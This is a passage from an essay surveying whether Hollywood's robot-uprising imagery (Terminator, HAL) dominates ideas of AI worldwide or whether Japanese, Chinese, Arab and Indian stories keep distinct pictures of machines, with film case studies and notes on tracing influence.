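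The British survey offers a small, accidental test of whether repeated exposure to images of AI teaches people the uprising story. Cave and colleagues observe that tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI news with the T-800, the Terminator model Schwarzenegger plays. They were therefore surprised that people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard the story (38.7%) than better-off respondents (47.1%). If repeated pictures taught people the story, and if tabloids have more readers in the first group, that group should have known it more often. Another gap fits the exposure theory better. More men (48.0%) than women (39.3%) knew the story, and science fiction has been aimed at adolescent boys for most of its history. Neither result is strong evidence, because the survey worded the uprising story loosely.

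A more direct method is to ask people which films they have seen and compare the answers with their attitudes. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* used a list of twelve films, half with generally positive robots, as in *WALL-E*, and half with generally negative ones, as in *The Terminator* and *2001*. It measured attitudes with an 11-item questionnaire about negative feelings towards robots. But this comparison cannot separate cause from effect, since people who already like robots probably watch more films about them. The researchers chose that version of the questionnaire because it works well in mainly English-speaking and Western populations, so anyone using it in Cairo or Jakarta would have to test it there first.

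An experiment would get closer to an answer. Researchers could show *The Terminator* to a randomly chosen half of a group and a film without robots to the other half, then ask everyone to describe AI. This would measure the effect of one viewing over an afternoon or a week, but not the effect of forty years of posters, sequels and headlines.

The films also compete with people's own experience of AI more than they did when Cave and colleagues ran their survey. ChatGPT did not exist then, and few people had talked with a capable AI. Someone in São Paulo who now uses a chatbot every day to write emails has a picture of AI that did not come from Hollywood, and may think of it first.

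### Films in government documents

Supporters of the view can reply that the films influence people with power, whatever the general public thinks. American defence officials use references to popular culture to explain the stakes and risks of military AI. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, describes these references as "rhetorical repertoires" and warns that talk of Terminators may hide more ordinary uses, such as data processing. But these officials are American, so their references are not evidence of Hollywood's influence abroad. They may also choose the films because their listeners know them, while thinking about the weapons quite differently themselves.

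France is a better example. Dihal and colleagues cite its national AI strategy as a major publication that acknowledges the influence of stories on AI and refers to English-language science fiction. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, wrote the strategy report for the French government in 2018. Near the beginning, he argues that wild and alarming fantasies have deeply influenced the public's ideas about AI and researchers' relationship with their own field. His examples are *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Her* and *Blade Runner*, along with much of literary science fiction.

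The passage only partly supports Dihal and colleagues. Villani gives no survey or other evidence that the films have influenced the French public, and may be repeating what many people in the field believe. The passage also doesn't mention *The Terminator* or Skynet, and *Her* is about a lonely man who falls in love with his operating system, not a war against machines. Villani calls such fantasies often ethnocentric, and so shares some of Cave and Dihal's doubts about them.

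Villani's choice of examples is more telling than the argument. To represent AI in fiction, Villani picked three English-language films and explained none of them, which makes them stock references. Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965), a French film in which a computer rules a city, was also a candidate and came out three years before HAL appeared. Kyrou (2018), a French commentary, quotes Villani's passage and then discusses examples from HAL 9000, using its English name, to the operating system in *Her*.

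Villani and Kyrou are specialists, however, and the examples they think of are a poor guide to what the French public would think of. Villani's report also appeared in English, and a writer who wants readers in both Paris and Toronto to recognise an example has good reason to choose Kubrick over Godard, even if Godard came to mind first.

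## The view that other countries keep their own pictures of AI

Some researchers think that many countries have their own famous fictional machines, and that Hollywood's have not replaced them. Villani referred to Kubrick, but a Japanese official who needed a famous robot could write "Doraemon" and expect every reader to picture a round blue cat. Dihal and colleagues argue that different religions, languages, philosophies, books and films have given people different ideas of AI. This argument depends on stories whose machines want and do different things from HAL or Skynet, and it is much stronger where many people know those stories. It can hold even where people know Hollywood's machines too.

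### Astro Boy and Doraemon

In Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, a scientist loses his son in a car accident and builds a robot that looks like the boy. When the robot doesn't grow, the scientist sells him to a circus. A kinder professor rescues Astro Boy. He goes to school and uses his great strength to protect people, although many of them look down on robots. He wants a family and fair treatment. The villains are often humans who have ordered a robot to do something terrible.

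In *Doraemon*, which the cartoonist Fujiko F. Fujio launched in 1969, a robot travels back in time to change a boy's life, a premise close to that of *The Terminator* fifteen years later. But the boy's great-great-grandson has sent the robot, because Nobita is so hapless that his failures will leave the family poor for generations. Doraemon lends him gadgets from the future, and Nobita usually gets into trouble by misusing them. Unlike HAL, Doraemon hopes his owner will learn to manage without him. In one well-known episode Doraemon has to go home, and Nobita fights the local bully alone so that the robot can leave without worrying.

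Dihal and colleagues think this is typical. In their account, Japanese stories express much less worry about lost jobs and robot rebellions, and tend to show machines as friends, helpers or dependable extensions of people. They attribute the difference to a philosophical tradition that stresses the connections between humans, animals and machines.

Japan is the best case for lasting national traditions because these characters have a mass audience. *Doraemon* has been on Japanese television since 1979, a new film comes out almost every year, and in 2008 the foreign ministry made the robot cat its "anime ambassador". The philosophical explanation is less convincing. Tezuka's robots sometimes rebel, and in "The Blue Knight", a story from 1965, even Astro Boy sides for a while with robots who want a country of their own. *Doraemon* and *Astro Boy* are also children's comics, and children's stories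 in most countries have friendly robots. *Doraemon* looks much less foreign next to *WALL-E* than next to *The Terminator*, which was made for adults. It may still matter that the robots Japanese people know best come from children's comics, while Americans often turn to films for adults when they want to talk about AI.

### China after the Soviet translations

In the 1970s the computer scientist Pascale Fung read a children's book with service robots and shopping by computer, and decided to build robots for a living. Fung and Etienne use this story to illustrate their claim that China missed the darker visions that shaped Western ideas of AI, because early Chinese science fiction was mostly translated Soviet literature, largely for children.

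Fung and Etienne place the Soviet translations in the early decades of the twentieth century, but science fiction reached China around 1902, twenty years before the Soviet Union existed. The Chinese writer Fei Dao gives a more accurate chronology in an interview printed with *The Storytelling Robot* (Fei Dao and Ash, 2025). Reformers such as Liang Qichao translated science fiction because they hoped it would spread scientific knowledge and help to modernise the country. Jules Verne's work reached Chinese readers through Japanese translations. Soviet fiction became a major model only after 1949, and its influence lasted less than two decades. Fung and Etienne themselves say it ended in the 1960s, when the Chinese and Soviet governments fell out.

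Chinese writers of that time also had their own ideas about machines and minds. *Integrating Humans with Machines* (2024) discusses a story from the early 1960s with a "Brain Broadcasting Center", which sounds like something from a recent novel about merging people with computers. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions* summarises a 2020 online seminar at which Wu Yan, a historian of science fiction, spoke. Wu said that stories from before the late 1970s hardly distinguished between computers, robots and AI, and portrayed all of them as educational and obedient servants.

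When Chinese science fiction revived between 1978 and 1983, writers began to examine the obedience of robot servants and to ask what moral rules these machines should follow. In a 1981 story by Wei Yahua, a man marries a robot who never refuses him anything and comes to regret it. Later writers moved on to machines that hide their intentions or might rebel.

Fei Dao's "The Storytelling Robot", first published in Chinese in 2013, gives a machine the same kind of problem as HAL. A king who cannot sleep without a story commands his robot storyteller to tell only the most marvellous tales. One night he demands the most marvellous story in the world. The robot describes an invincible army charging at an unbreakable city wall, then stops because it has found two endings that its mathematical model of storytelling rates exactly equal. The king orders it to tell both, but it refuses because its duty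 is to tell a single perfect story. When he then orders it to continue with either one, it says nothing and the light in its eyes goes out.

HAL also had conflicting orders and killed all but one of the crew, whereas Fei Dao's robot breaks down without hurting anyone. The scientists who repair it warn the king not to contradict himself again, because the robot has developed something like a principle and they cannot erase the earlier command without losing all the stories. As the king ages, he grows fond of the robot, which tells him that it suffers whenever it thinks of giving up one ending for the other. After he dies, the robot does not resist when the scientists wipe its memory and put it in a museum.

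English readers can easily miss a Chinese element in the plot. The Chinese word for "contradiction", 矛盾, literally means "spear-shield", after an ancient tale about a merchant who sells a spear that can pierce anything and a shield that nothing can pierce. The army and the wall are the same puzzle on a larger scale. The story is distinctive, but it is not isolated from English-language fiction. Fei Dao has read Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov, and Asimov's robots had been seizing up over conflicting orders since the 1940s.

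Another of his robots is equally dutiful. Nummi's (2022) master's thesis, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*, analyses "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales", in which a king orders a robot soldier to become the greatest liar of all time. The robot falls into a black hole and escapes from death to finish the job. Nummi reads the story as expressing a belief that machines are loyal to people. A reader who had just seen *2001* might instead find the robot's devotion to its mission alarming.

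In *Goodnight, Melancholy* (Xia Jia, 2017), which appeared in Chinese in 2015, the narrator is a depressed woman who lives with two robots that keep her company. Nocko, who looks like a baby seal, is learning to talk and sulks for attention because the designers modelled his behaviour on young children. Lindy is a stuffed toy with cameras behind her button eyes, and the story's entry in the Machine Vision database identifies her as a psychological support robot. Other chapters imagine that the British mathematician Alan Turing built a conversation machine called Christopher shortly before his death. When Turing tells it he has a criminal conviction, it answers, "I'm sorry, Alan. That makes me sad."

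Loneliness is the main fear in the story. A human worker in a distant service centre steers the robot that cleans the narrator's flat, hidden behind its cartoon face, and the worker and narrator never meet. In Cave and Dihal's scheme of hopes and fears, this is closer to alienation than to uprising. Half of the story takes place in England, which shows that a Chinese writer can depart from Hollywood's plots without using Chinese material.

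In Han Song's novel *Red Star Over America* (2000), which Nummi also describes, China becomes a superpower by submitting to an AI called Amando, which plans everyone's life and looks after their happiness as best it can. VIKI in *I, Robot* also takes charge of people for their own good, but has to impose a curfew on them.

Other Chinese stories are less friendly. *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future*, an article on the Shanghai news site Shine, describes an anthology of 14 stories by 12 Chinese authors in which AI can be an innocent creature or a powerful destroyer. At the Berggruen seminar, the critic Sanfeng said it was hard to exaggerate how much the British television series *Black Mirror* had influenced recent Chinese fiction about AI, citing work by Xia Jia as one example. Fung and Etienne list the series among the works that made the West afraid of AI.

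It is also unclear how many people in China know Fei Dao's robot storyteller or Xia Jia's robot Lindy, which are both far less famous than Doraemon. The magazine *Science Fiction World*, which published both authors, has a very large readership, but Fei Dao told Ash in 2013 that most of its readers were students and that most people gave up science fiction once they started work. He hoped the praise for Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* would change this.

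### The Arab world and the Cairo workshop

In "The City of Brass", a tale from the *Thousand and One Nights*, travellers find a brass horseman who turns to show them the way. Dihal and colleagues use the tale to argue that Arabic writers have imagined intelligent machines for more than a thousand years.

Engineers in the region also built moving figures. Al-Jazari, who served a court in what is now south-eastern Turkey, completed *The Book of Knowledge of Ingenious Mechanical Devices* in 1206. In his elephant clock, a bowl with a small hole floats in a tank of water and takes half an hour to fill. As the bowl sinks, it releases a metal ball that drops into the mouth of a serpent. The ball's weight tips the serpent forward, which pulls the bowl back up and restarts the clock. Al-Jazari also designed a basin for washing hands, with one mechanical servant to offer soap and another to offer a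 towel.

These devices serve people but have no minds, so they are ancestors of AI only in a loose sense. Dihal and colleagues suggest that a long history of such stories has a cumulative effect on what people hope for and expect, though they do not claim that the old stories directly influenced new technology. The cumulative effect is difficult to test, because the stories could shape the expectations of a programmer in Cairo who has never heard of al-Jazari.

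Modern Arabic science fiction took shape in the 1950s. The Egyptian television series *Al Nihaya* ("The End") is about a cyborg called Zain in the year 2120. Dihal and colleagues find heavy-handed references in it to *Blade Runner*, *Terminator* and *Star Wars*, but its politics are new. The United States has fallen apart, and Arab states have won a war for Jerusalem, where the series takes place. The anthologies *Iraq +100* and *Palestine +100* imagine those places a century after the American invasion of 2003 and the Palestinian displacement of 1948, with androids and AI among their technologies. *Speculative Data Futures*, a set of three stories by Arab women, features an app that helps women move safely around Palestinian cities, implanted chips that collect refugees' memories so that Syria can be rebuilt, and an Egyptian government database on sexual harassment. The technology in these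 three stories can cause trouble without rebelling, depending on who holds the information and what they do with it.

All these works have to compete with imports. Dihal and colleagues report that foreign productions such as *The Terminator*, *Star Trek* and *Battlestar Galactica* dominate over underfunded local ones, but they give no audience figures. The same three titles appear in the abstract of a workshop talk by the Saudi novelist Yasser Bahjatt, who argued that films like these make most people think of robots when they hear about AI. The claim by Dihal and colleagues is plausible, but it may depend heavily on this one well-informed speaker.

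Some of the imports are Japanese. Dihal and colleagues single out *Grendizer*, an animated series that Arab television stations have made famous. The series shows that America is not the only foreign source of robots, but not that Arab viewers absorbed a Japanese idea of AI, because its giant robot has a pilot and no will of its own.

The workshop took place in Cairo on 13 October 2019. Dihal's Cambridge centre organised it with the Access to Knowledge for Development Center at the American University in Cairo. Fifteen panellists, including novelists, engineers, an anthropologist, a film-maker and a journalist, spoke in English or Arabic. Dihal and colleagues combined the discussions with a review of published work, and arrived at six key findings:

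1. Western ideas of success, development, progress and industrialisation strongly influence what people in the region hope for from technology.
2. The region's history of imagining intelligent machines goes back to the Islamic Golden Age, between the ninth and fourteenth centuries.
3. Islam does not feature in the wider discussion there of what AI means for society and culture.
4. Start-ups, online communities and other grassroots efforts express local hopes, while government drives for innovation often respond to Western ideas of development.
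5. Views on automation and the future of work are bound up with existing questions of inequality and development.
6. Giving human features to real or fictional AI tends to reinforce gender stereotypes, and people often imagine robots as servants, usually female domestic helpers.

The first finding makes it harder to use the region as an example of an independent tradition. Dihal and colleagues trace the pattern to the colonial period, which they date from Napoleon's expedition to Egypt in 1798. Western scholars described the region as in long decline, and many people there came to accept the description. Today, the United Arab Emirates hires Western designers for projects such as Dubai's Museum of the Future.

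But a government that wants to be modern in a Western way has not necessarily taken anything from Hollywood. It has borrowed the hopeful idea that AI brings growth and prestige, whereas *The Terminator* is about the end of civilisation. The country that a government takes as its model can also change. In the 1960s Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, looked to the Soviet Union as a model of modernity, and Egyptian films and magazines took up space travel. The first finding therefore weakens the case for a separate Arab tradition but gives little support to the claim that Hollywood supplies the default picture of AI.

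The evidence for the other findings is uneven. The third is based partly on the fact that nobody at the workshop answered the only explicit question about Islam and AI, which was whether driverless cars could comply with Sharia. For the fourth, Dihal and colleagues cite companies such as Halan, an Egyptian ride-hailing service for three-wheeled taxis, which is a good example of local invention but not a story about an intelligent machine. The sixth has a clearer example in Ruby, a robot maid in a popular Egyptian comedy sketch from the 1980s who readily obeys the main character's orders. The Chinese stories that Wu describes also had obedient servants, so this picture is not unique to the Arab world.

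One of the Cambridge researchers, Tomasz Hollanek, told Al-Fanar Media, a news site on Arab education and research, that the best way to explore local visions of the future is through stories about AI based on the realities of people in the Middle East. That is good advice for writers and film-makers, but it doesn't show how many such stories people there already know.

### What a collection of experts can show

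The Cairo workshop was one of eleven in the Global AI Narratives project. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which ran the project from 2018 to 2022, says it aimed to understand how different cultures see the risks and benefits of AI and what influences those views. DeepMind, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Leverhulme Trust paid for the project. The organisers brought local scholars together with writers, artists and engineers and asked them which stories mattered.

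*Imagining AI*, the book that Cave and Dihal edited at the end of the project, takes a similar approach. After two general chapters, specialists contribute six chapters on Europe; six on the Americas and the Pacific; four on Africa, the Middle East and South Asia; and seven on East and Southeast Asia, including four on China. Their subjects include stories by the Bengali writer and film-maker Satyajit Ray, an Italian cyberpunk comic and recent Chilean science fiction.

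Soviet science fiction had dangerous robots, but it also gave children one as harmless as Astro Boy. Elektronik, the hero of Yevgeny Veltistov's children's books and a popular 1979 television film, is a robot boy who wants to become human. He runs away from his inventor, meets a schoolboy who looks exactly like him and takes the boy's place in class. Anton Pervushin's chapter on Soviet science fiction alludes to him in its title, "Boys from a Suitcase", and its subtitle pairs "the evil robot" with "the funny robot".

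Asking experts to choose the works is a sensible way to show that people outside Hollywood have imagined different machines. A few good examples are enough, and only someone who reads the language is likely to find them. But a scholar who has agreed to write about AI in Chilean fiction will naturally choose interesting Chilean novels, and finding out whether more Chileans have read those novels or seen *The Matrix* would be a different task. Also, the South Korean chapter is about government policy and the Chilean one is about fiction, so a difference between them could be a difference between civil servants and novelists rather than between countries.

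The Berggruen seminar, the Cairo report and *Imagining AI* also share contributors, which is part of the reason they agree when they do. Wu Yan and Sanfeng, who gave the main talks at the seminar, also wrote chapters on Chinese fiction for the book, and the Cambridge centre co-hosted the seminar. The five researchers who reported on the Cairo workshop wrote the book's chapter on the same region.

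To find out how common the different machines are, a researcher would have to choose the works by a fixed rule. They could, for instance, take every story with a robot published in 2015 in *Science Fiction World* and in an American magazine, and record what each robot wants. To learn how widely people know the stories, they would also need sales or viewing figures, or a survey.

### A friendly East and a fearful West

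Writers often use examples like these to draw a simple contrast between East and West. In Fung and Etienne's version, robots are assistants and companions in China, while Western media turn them into rebels. But it is easy to pick examples that fit. Doraemon and Skynet make the East look friendly and the West fearful, while WALL-E and MOSS, the computer in the Chinese film *The Wandering Earth* that decides to abandon the people on Earth, suggest the opposite.

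The contrast also treats whole countries, and even groups of countries, as if each held a single view of AI. Even accounts of Japan alone differ. Dihal and colleagues present it as a country whose stories portray machines as friends, while Fung and Etienne find a "doomsday malaise" in Japan that they connect with the memory of the atomic bomb. Fung and Etienne also set Japan apart from China, despite the two countries' similar Buddhist and Confucian heritage. Egypt does not clearly belong on either side of the contrast, and Nummi, who uses "western" and "eastern" for convenience, concedes that the terms owe more to colonial history than to real cultural units.

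The Chinese writers at the Berggruen seminar also disagreed with one another. Xia Jia denied that there is any essential "Chineseness" and attributed the differences to China's particular experience of modernisation. Chen Qiufan said that a whole generation of Chinese authors had begun by imitating Western ones. Baoshu thought that Chinese stories often have recognisable features, such as a grand sense of history or an interest in duty to one's parents, but did not think writers had to include them.

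Baoshu's position suggests the best reply, which is that countries can differ in emphasis without having a national mind. Suppose that robots rebel in 20 of the 100 best-known robot stories in Japan and in 50 of the 100 best-known in the United States. Both countries would have many loyal robots and many rebels, so anyone could find examples to support either stereotype. But a child who came across ten of these stories at random would find, on average, two with rebellions in Japan and five in the United States. That could affect what the child expects from a machine, whatever the reason for the difference and however much the writers had borrowed from one another.

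These numbers are invented, and the reply can succeed only if someone finds real ones. Counting would require some difficult decisions. For example, Fei Dao's storyteller refuses its king's direct order on principle, then sits at his bedside until he dies.

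## The view that local and foreign stories have merged or share older sources

Even a careful count would include some works that belong on both sides. In the Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), a robot carries off his maker's bride, much as the demon king Ravana carries off Sita in the *Ramayana*, the ancient Indian epic. The robot has one human eye and one scarred metal eye, and he announces that he has created Terminators. Someone who thinks Hollywood supplies the world's picture of AI could cite this film, as could someone who thinks national traditions last.

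A third view is that stories often can't be sorted neatly into "imported" and "local". Film-makers outside the United States rework what they take from American films. The robot uprising plot, which people tend to credit to Hollywood, appeared on stage in Prague in 1921, long before HAL or Skynet.

### From the golem to *I, Robot*

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot". Čapek credited it to his brother Josef, and it comes from *robota*, the Czech word for the forced labour of serfs. In the play, an island factory assembles robots from artificial flesh to supply the whole world with cheap workers. Ten years later, the robots revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, the factory's head of construction, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. While the robots besiege the factory, the managers wonder whether they should have made national robots that could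 not understand one another's languages, so that they could never have joined forces.

Čapek's play *R.U.R.* has older sources. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student creates a living being and abandons it, and it takes revenge on the people he loves. In Jewish legend, a rabbi shapes a golem out of clay and brings it to life with a sacred word. In the best-known version, set in Prague, the golem protects the Jewish community until it gets out of hand and the rabbi has to remove the word. Čapek later said he had noticed only after finishing *R.U.R.* that it was a golem story with mass production added.

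Bode and colleagues trace the frightening machines of English-language fiction back to *Frankenstein*. Schmer-Galunder's *Culture in the Code* (2026) places *R.U.R.*, HAL and *The Terminator* in an older tradition that begins with Talos and Pandora. Those two are doubtful sources for the uprising plot because neither rebelled. Talos, a bronze giant, guarded Crete as he was supposed to, and Pandora brought trouble to humanity because the gods had made her for that purpose. Similarities between works also don't show that the creators of the later ones knew the earlier ones.

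The route from *R.U.R.* to America is well documented as far as the theatre. The play opened in New York in October 1922, ran for 184 performances and reached Los Angeles the next year. Čapek's play ends with two robots who fall in love, and Alquist recognises them as a new Adam and Eve. Nigel Playfair, who adapted the play for the British stage, cut the last act heavily, including most of Alquist's final speech, and the New York production used his text. His changes for English-speaking audiences brought the Czech story closer to the plot that Hollywood later made famous. Čapek was disappointed that critics found the play pessimistic or took it for an updated *Frankenstein*, and the cuts may be partly to blame.

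After that, the best-documented line of influence runs through Isaac Asimov, who thought *R.U.R.* a terrible play but an immortal one because it introduced the word "robot". His Three Laws forbid the kind of revolt that Čapek's robots carry out, though the robots in the film *I, Robot* revolt anyway. No such line leads to *The Terminator*, which James Cameron traced to a nightmare he had. The only writer the film acknowledges is an American, Harlan Ellison. Its backers added his name to the credits, over Cameron's objections, to settle a claim that the film drew on Ellison's television scripts.

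Calling the uprising plot a "Hollywood trope" is therefore wrong about where it came from, but may still be right about how it reaches people now. Translators had put *R.U.R.* into thirty languages by 1923, so Asimov's belief that the word "robot" passed from Czech into English and from English into every other language with science fiction is probably too simple. The 1935 Soviet film *Loss of Sensation* used the initials R.U.R. for its robots but took its story from a Ukrainian novel of 1929. Russian and Ukrainian audiences did not need Hollywood to hear about dangerous robots. Polish audiences may not have needed it either, which would explain why Derecki could treat the robot revolt as an old favourite in 1987. A screenwriter starting work today, however, is much more likely to have seen *The Terminator* than to have read Čapek.

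An experiment in *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) suggests that people know old stories mainly in their latest form. Beguš asked 250 Americans to continue a story in which someone creates an artificial human, and either the creator or another person falls in love with it. The version in which the creator falls in love is the plot of Pygmalion, the sculptor in Ovid's *Metamorphoses* who loves his own statue. Beguš takes the results to confirm that the myth is everywhere in the collective imagination, but the instructions had already supplied most of it. The more interesting result is that participants wrote about scientific or technological inventions, although Ovid's hero is an artist and the instructions mentioned no laboratory. The phrase "artificial human" may have nudged them that way, but they still produced the modern version of the story, which is the one films tell.

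### Robots in Indian, Chinese and Japanese films

Five examples show how much film-makers can change. The middle column lists the levels at which each resembles American films, whether or not the resemblance comes from borrowing.

| Film | Resembles American films in | Model the makers acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| *Enthiran* (Tamil, 2010) | Name, image, plot and frame | None: the director calls the idea original |
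| *Ra.One* (Hindi, 2011) | Plot | Ravana, through the title |
| *2.0* (Tamil, 2018) | Part of the plot | *Enthiran*, as its sequel |
| *The Wandering Earth* and its prequel (Chinese, 2019 and 2023) | Image, plot and frame | *2001* and *Terminator 2*, as general influences |
| *AI Amok* (Japanese, 2020) | Frame and part of the plot | Unclear |

A title in a local language can be a poor guide to how local a film is. *Enthiran*, the highest-earning Indian film of its year, has a Tamil title. Its director, Shankar, had planned to call it *Robot*, but the state of Tamil Nadu gave tax exemptions to films with Tamil titles. The Hindi version kept *Robot*.

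The scientist Vaseegaran builds Chitti, a robot with his own face, for the Indian army. Chitti is obedient and literal-minded, but after Vaseegaran teaches him emotions, he falls in love with Vaseegaran's girlfriend, Sana, and ruins his own army assessment. Vaseegaran chops him up with an axe, but a jealous colleague, Bohra, rebuilds him with a red chip that removes his moral restraints. Chitti then abducts Sana from her wedding, kills Bohra and manufactures hundreds of armed copies of himself.

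Chitti attacks people after being disappointed in love and corrupted by a villain, whereas Skynet attacks without either. The ending departs even further from Hollywood. Once Vaseegaran has removed the chip, Chitti becomes kind again and gives a court the evidence that saves his maker from execution. The court still orders Chitti's destruction, and he takes himself apart while apologising and saying goodbye, whereas HAL kills to avoid being disconnected.

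Foreign films have also influenced Hollywood. The Russo brothers, who directed later films in the *Avengers* series, have said that the climax of *Enthiran* inspired a climax planned for *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) that its makers dropped.

Bode and colleagues say that three films named by their Indian survey respondents, *Enthiran*, *2.0* and *Ra.One*, echo English-language stories such as that of an AI uprising. That description fits *Enthiran* best. *2.0* does recall *Terminator 2*, because Vaseegaran brings back Chitti, a dangerous robot, as a protector. But the mobile phones that fly out of people's hands and kill in *2.0* have no minds of their own. They are controlled by the spirit of a dead bird-lover, who blames phone signals for the deaths of birds.

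*Ra.One* is closer to *Terminator 2*. A video-game villain escapes into the real world to hunt a boy who beat him at the game, and a second character from the game, with the face of the boy's dead father, protects him. The villain's name, Ra.One, sounds like Ravana, and the hero's, G.One, sounds like *jeevan*, a Hindi word for life. An Indian viewer can recognise the pursuit from an American film and the villain from a much older story. Chitti also appears briefly, so by 2011 an Indian film could borrow a famous robot from another Indian film.

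In *The Wandering Earth*, humanity uses giant engines to push the planet away from a dying sun. When a collision with Jupiter looks certain, MOSS, the computer that runs the accompanying space station, puts the crew into hibernation and prepares to leave with a store of seeds and embryos. The astronaut Liu Peiqiang breaks out and tries to stop it. A spacewalk turns deadly, as in *2001*, and Liu disables MOSS with fire. In *Not All Who Wander*, a conversation between two reviewers, Sorg and Pearce (2019) say that MOSS sounds like HAL, but also like GERTY in *Moon* and the ship's robot in *WALL-E*. Those two are variations on HAL, so a film-maker could have picked up the voice and the red camera eye from them without going back to Kubrick.

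In the first film, MOSS is carrying out a plan to save the station that the world government has already approved, so it is not exactly rebelling. HAL, too, was following secret orders. But Liu's argument with MOSS is about whether to give up on home and family, because his son is on Earth, which the station is about to abandon.

In China Film Insider's *CFI Interview*, the director, Frant Gwo, named *2001*, *Terminator 2* and *Interstellar* as favourite science fiction films that had influenced him. He didn't mention HAL or MOSS, so his answer is good evidence that he knew the films but weaker evidence that they influenced MOSS. He also said he had built the story around a father and son because Chinese audiences were less comfortable with robots.

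The production handbook by Wang and Wang (2022), *The Making of The Wandering Earth*, suggests a practical reason why a film might keep Hollywood's familiar imagery but change what the characters want. According to the production designer, Gao Ang, Chinese audiences had seen so much Hollywood science fiction that they judged designs by whether they resembled it. The team that designed the computer displays studied *Star Trek*, *Transformers*, *Star Wars* and *Interstellar*, but found each style too recognisable to copy. Gwo, the director, thought that a Chinese *Iron Man* with a translated script and the same budget would fail. He argued that Chinese audiences care more about land and a settled life than about conquering space, though this is a generalisation and he had a film to promote.

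Liu Cixin's original story does not include the AI MOSS. According to the Chinese journalist 师 (2023), Gwo explained that the prequel adds today's algorithms and virtual worlds to the story, and turns the book's quarrel between supporters of the Earth and supporters of spaceships into one between reality and the virtual. The AI thus replaced a conflict among humans, a change Gwo attributed to current technology. The prequel also makes MOSS much more dangerous. In a scene during the credits, MOSS reveals that it helped cause the film's disasters and regards humanity as a threat.

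One essay, *The Ignition of Species Being*, nevertheless reads MOSS as a benefactor that does work people would otherwise have to do together, and that they submit to as they might to a god. This reading fits the film's theme of collective effort better than the credits scene. Viewers may learn more about MOSS's motives from the next film, whose first part is due in February 2027. When a member of the public asked Gwo whether MOSS had planned a fatal car crash, he replied that 5,000 crashes had happened at the same moment and that this was a hint about the third film.

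The Japanese title of Yu Irie's *AI Amok*, *AI hōkai*, means "AI collapse". In the film, a medical AI called Nozomi looks after the health of an ageing Japan, until it begins to sort the population into people who should live and people who should die. The police blame its inventor and hunt him with a surveillance AI, but the real culprit is a police official. The story is still about control, but it focuses on which humans have control and what they think an old or poor person is worth. Warner Bros. distributed the film, so the business side of this Japanese production was also partly American.

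In both *Enthiran* and *AI Amok*, a person corrupts the machine. This is weak evidence for a theory about Asia, because the German film *Metropolis* (1927) already had a robot that follows human orders to wreak havoc, and in *The Wandering Earth 2* MOSS seems to need no human villain.

### Copying, common source or coincidence

Two films may have similar plots because one maker copied the other, both drew on an older story, or people anywhere can develop the same fear. Any society with servants, slaves or serfs has reason to imagine them turning on their masters, and Čapek named his robots after the forced labor of serfs.

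Names and images are stronger evidence of copying than plots. As an example with invented percentages, suppose that a robot turns on its maker in 90% of films that copy *The Terminator* and in 45% of other robot films. Finding that plot in a film would only double the odds of copying. If a half-metal face with one exposed eye appears in 30% of the copies and 1% of the others, finding it would multiply the odds by 30. Starting from even odds, the plot alone would raise the probability of copying to 67%, and the face alone to 97%.

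Dates can only rule out a source. A maker's admission of copying is better evidence than a denial, because someone accused of copying has an obvious reason to deny it. But admissions can also be self-serving, since a director may like being compared with Kubrick. To tell whether one story was copied from another or both came from an older source, a researcher needs details that occur in only one of the possible sources.

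Coincidence is the hardest of the three to prove, because stories that seem to have been invented separately may share an older source. In the *Liezi*, an old Daoist text, a craftsman shows a Chinese king a mechanical man that sings and dances. When it winks at the king's concubines, the king flies into a rage and the craftsman takes it apart. The mechanical man resembles Shankar's robot Chitti more than the Terminator does, since both court the wrong woman and end in pieces, but nobody would suggest that Shankar copied the *Liezi*. Two cultures may have invented the same story, though some scholars think the *Liezi* took it from a Buddhist tale from India, translated into Chinese in the third century, in which a mechanical man winks at a queen.

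Hollywood's influence on *Enthiran* is clearer in some elements than in others. The name "Terminators" is certainly American, and Shankar presumably wanted the audience to notice the reference. The damaged face is almost as clearly American, and it plausibly came through Legacy Effects, the American company that built the mechanical Chitti. Its founders were veterans of Stan Winston's studio, which had made the Terminator's metal skeleton. Shankar said the film was a purely original idea, but that cannot be true of these details.

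This view may explain the plot better. *The Terminator* has no robot in love, no quarrel with a maker and no interrupted wedding. *Frankenstein* has close equivalents of all three. The creature longs for a mate, turns on his maker and kills the bride on her wedding night. These parallels point to the older source, though its influence perhaps came through Hollywood, because the monster also abducts the bride in the American film *Bride of Frankenstein* (1935). The abduction matches Ravana's story equally well.

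*Enthiran* also has possible Indian sources. In the 2002 Kannada film *Hollywood*, a scientist's robot falls in love with the scientist's girlfriend. That plot is closer to *Enthiran* than anything in Cameron's films, and *Hollywood* came out eight years earlier. But Shankar had already pitched a version of his story to *Enthiran*'s star, Rajinikanth, in 1996. The Tamil writer Aarur Thamizhnadan accused the makers of taking the story from his novel *Jugiba*, also from 1996. They denied it, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. A dated copy of Shankar's first outline would help with both questions. If it had the love story but not the metal eye, the Terminator imagery was added later to a plot that came from somewhere else.

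## What newspapers outside English show

The three views imply different things about newspapers. If Hollywood supplies the world's default picture of AI, a journalist in Hamburg or Shanghai should use Skynet or the Terminator's metal skull as shorthand for AI without explaining it. If national traditions have lasted, machines from local stories should appear instead. If the stories have merged, newspapers should contain some of each, which makes this view hard to refute. News is in some ways a better test than film, because a film about AI nearly always needs a machine with a personality, while an article about a bank's new software doesn't.

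The most complete evidence comes from German news. Most researchers recorded what the articles were about or what their pictures showed, so their findings are only indirect evidence of how often journalists refer to films.

### What German articles are about

Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022), in *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, analysed 4,968 German articles from 2018 to 2021 that mentioned AI in the title or opening paragraph. The articles came from national and regional newspapers, broadcasters' websites and computer magazines.

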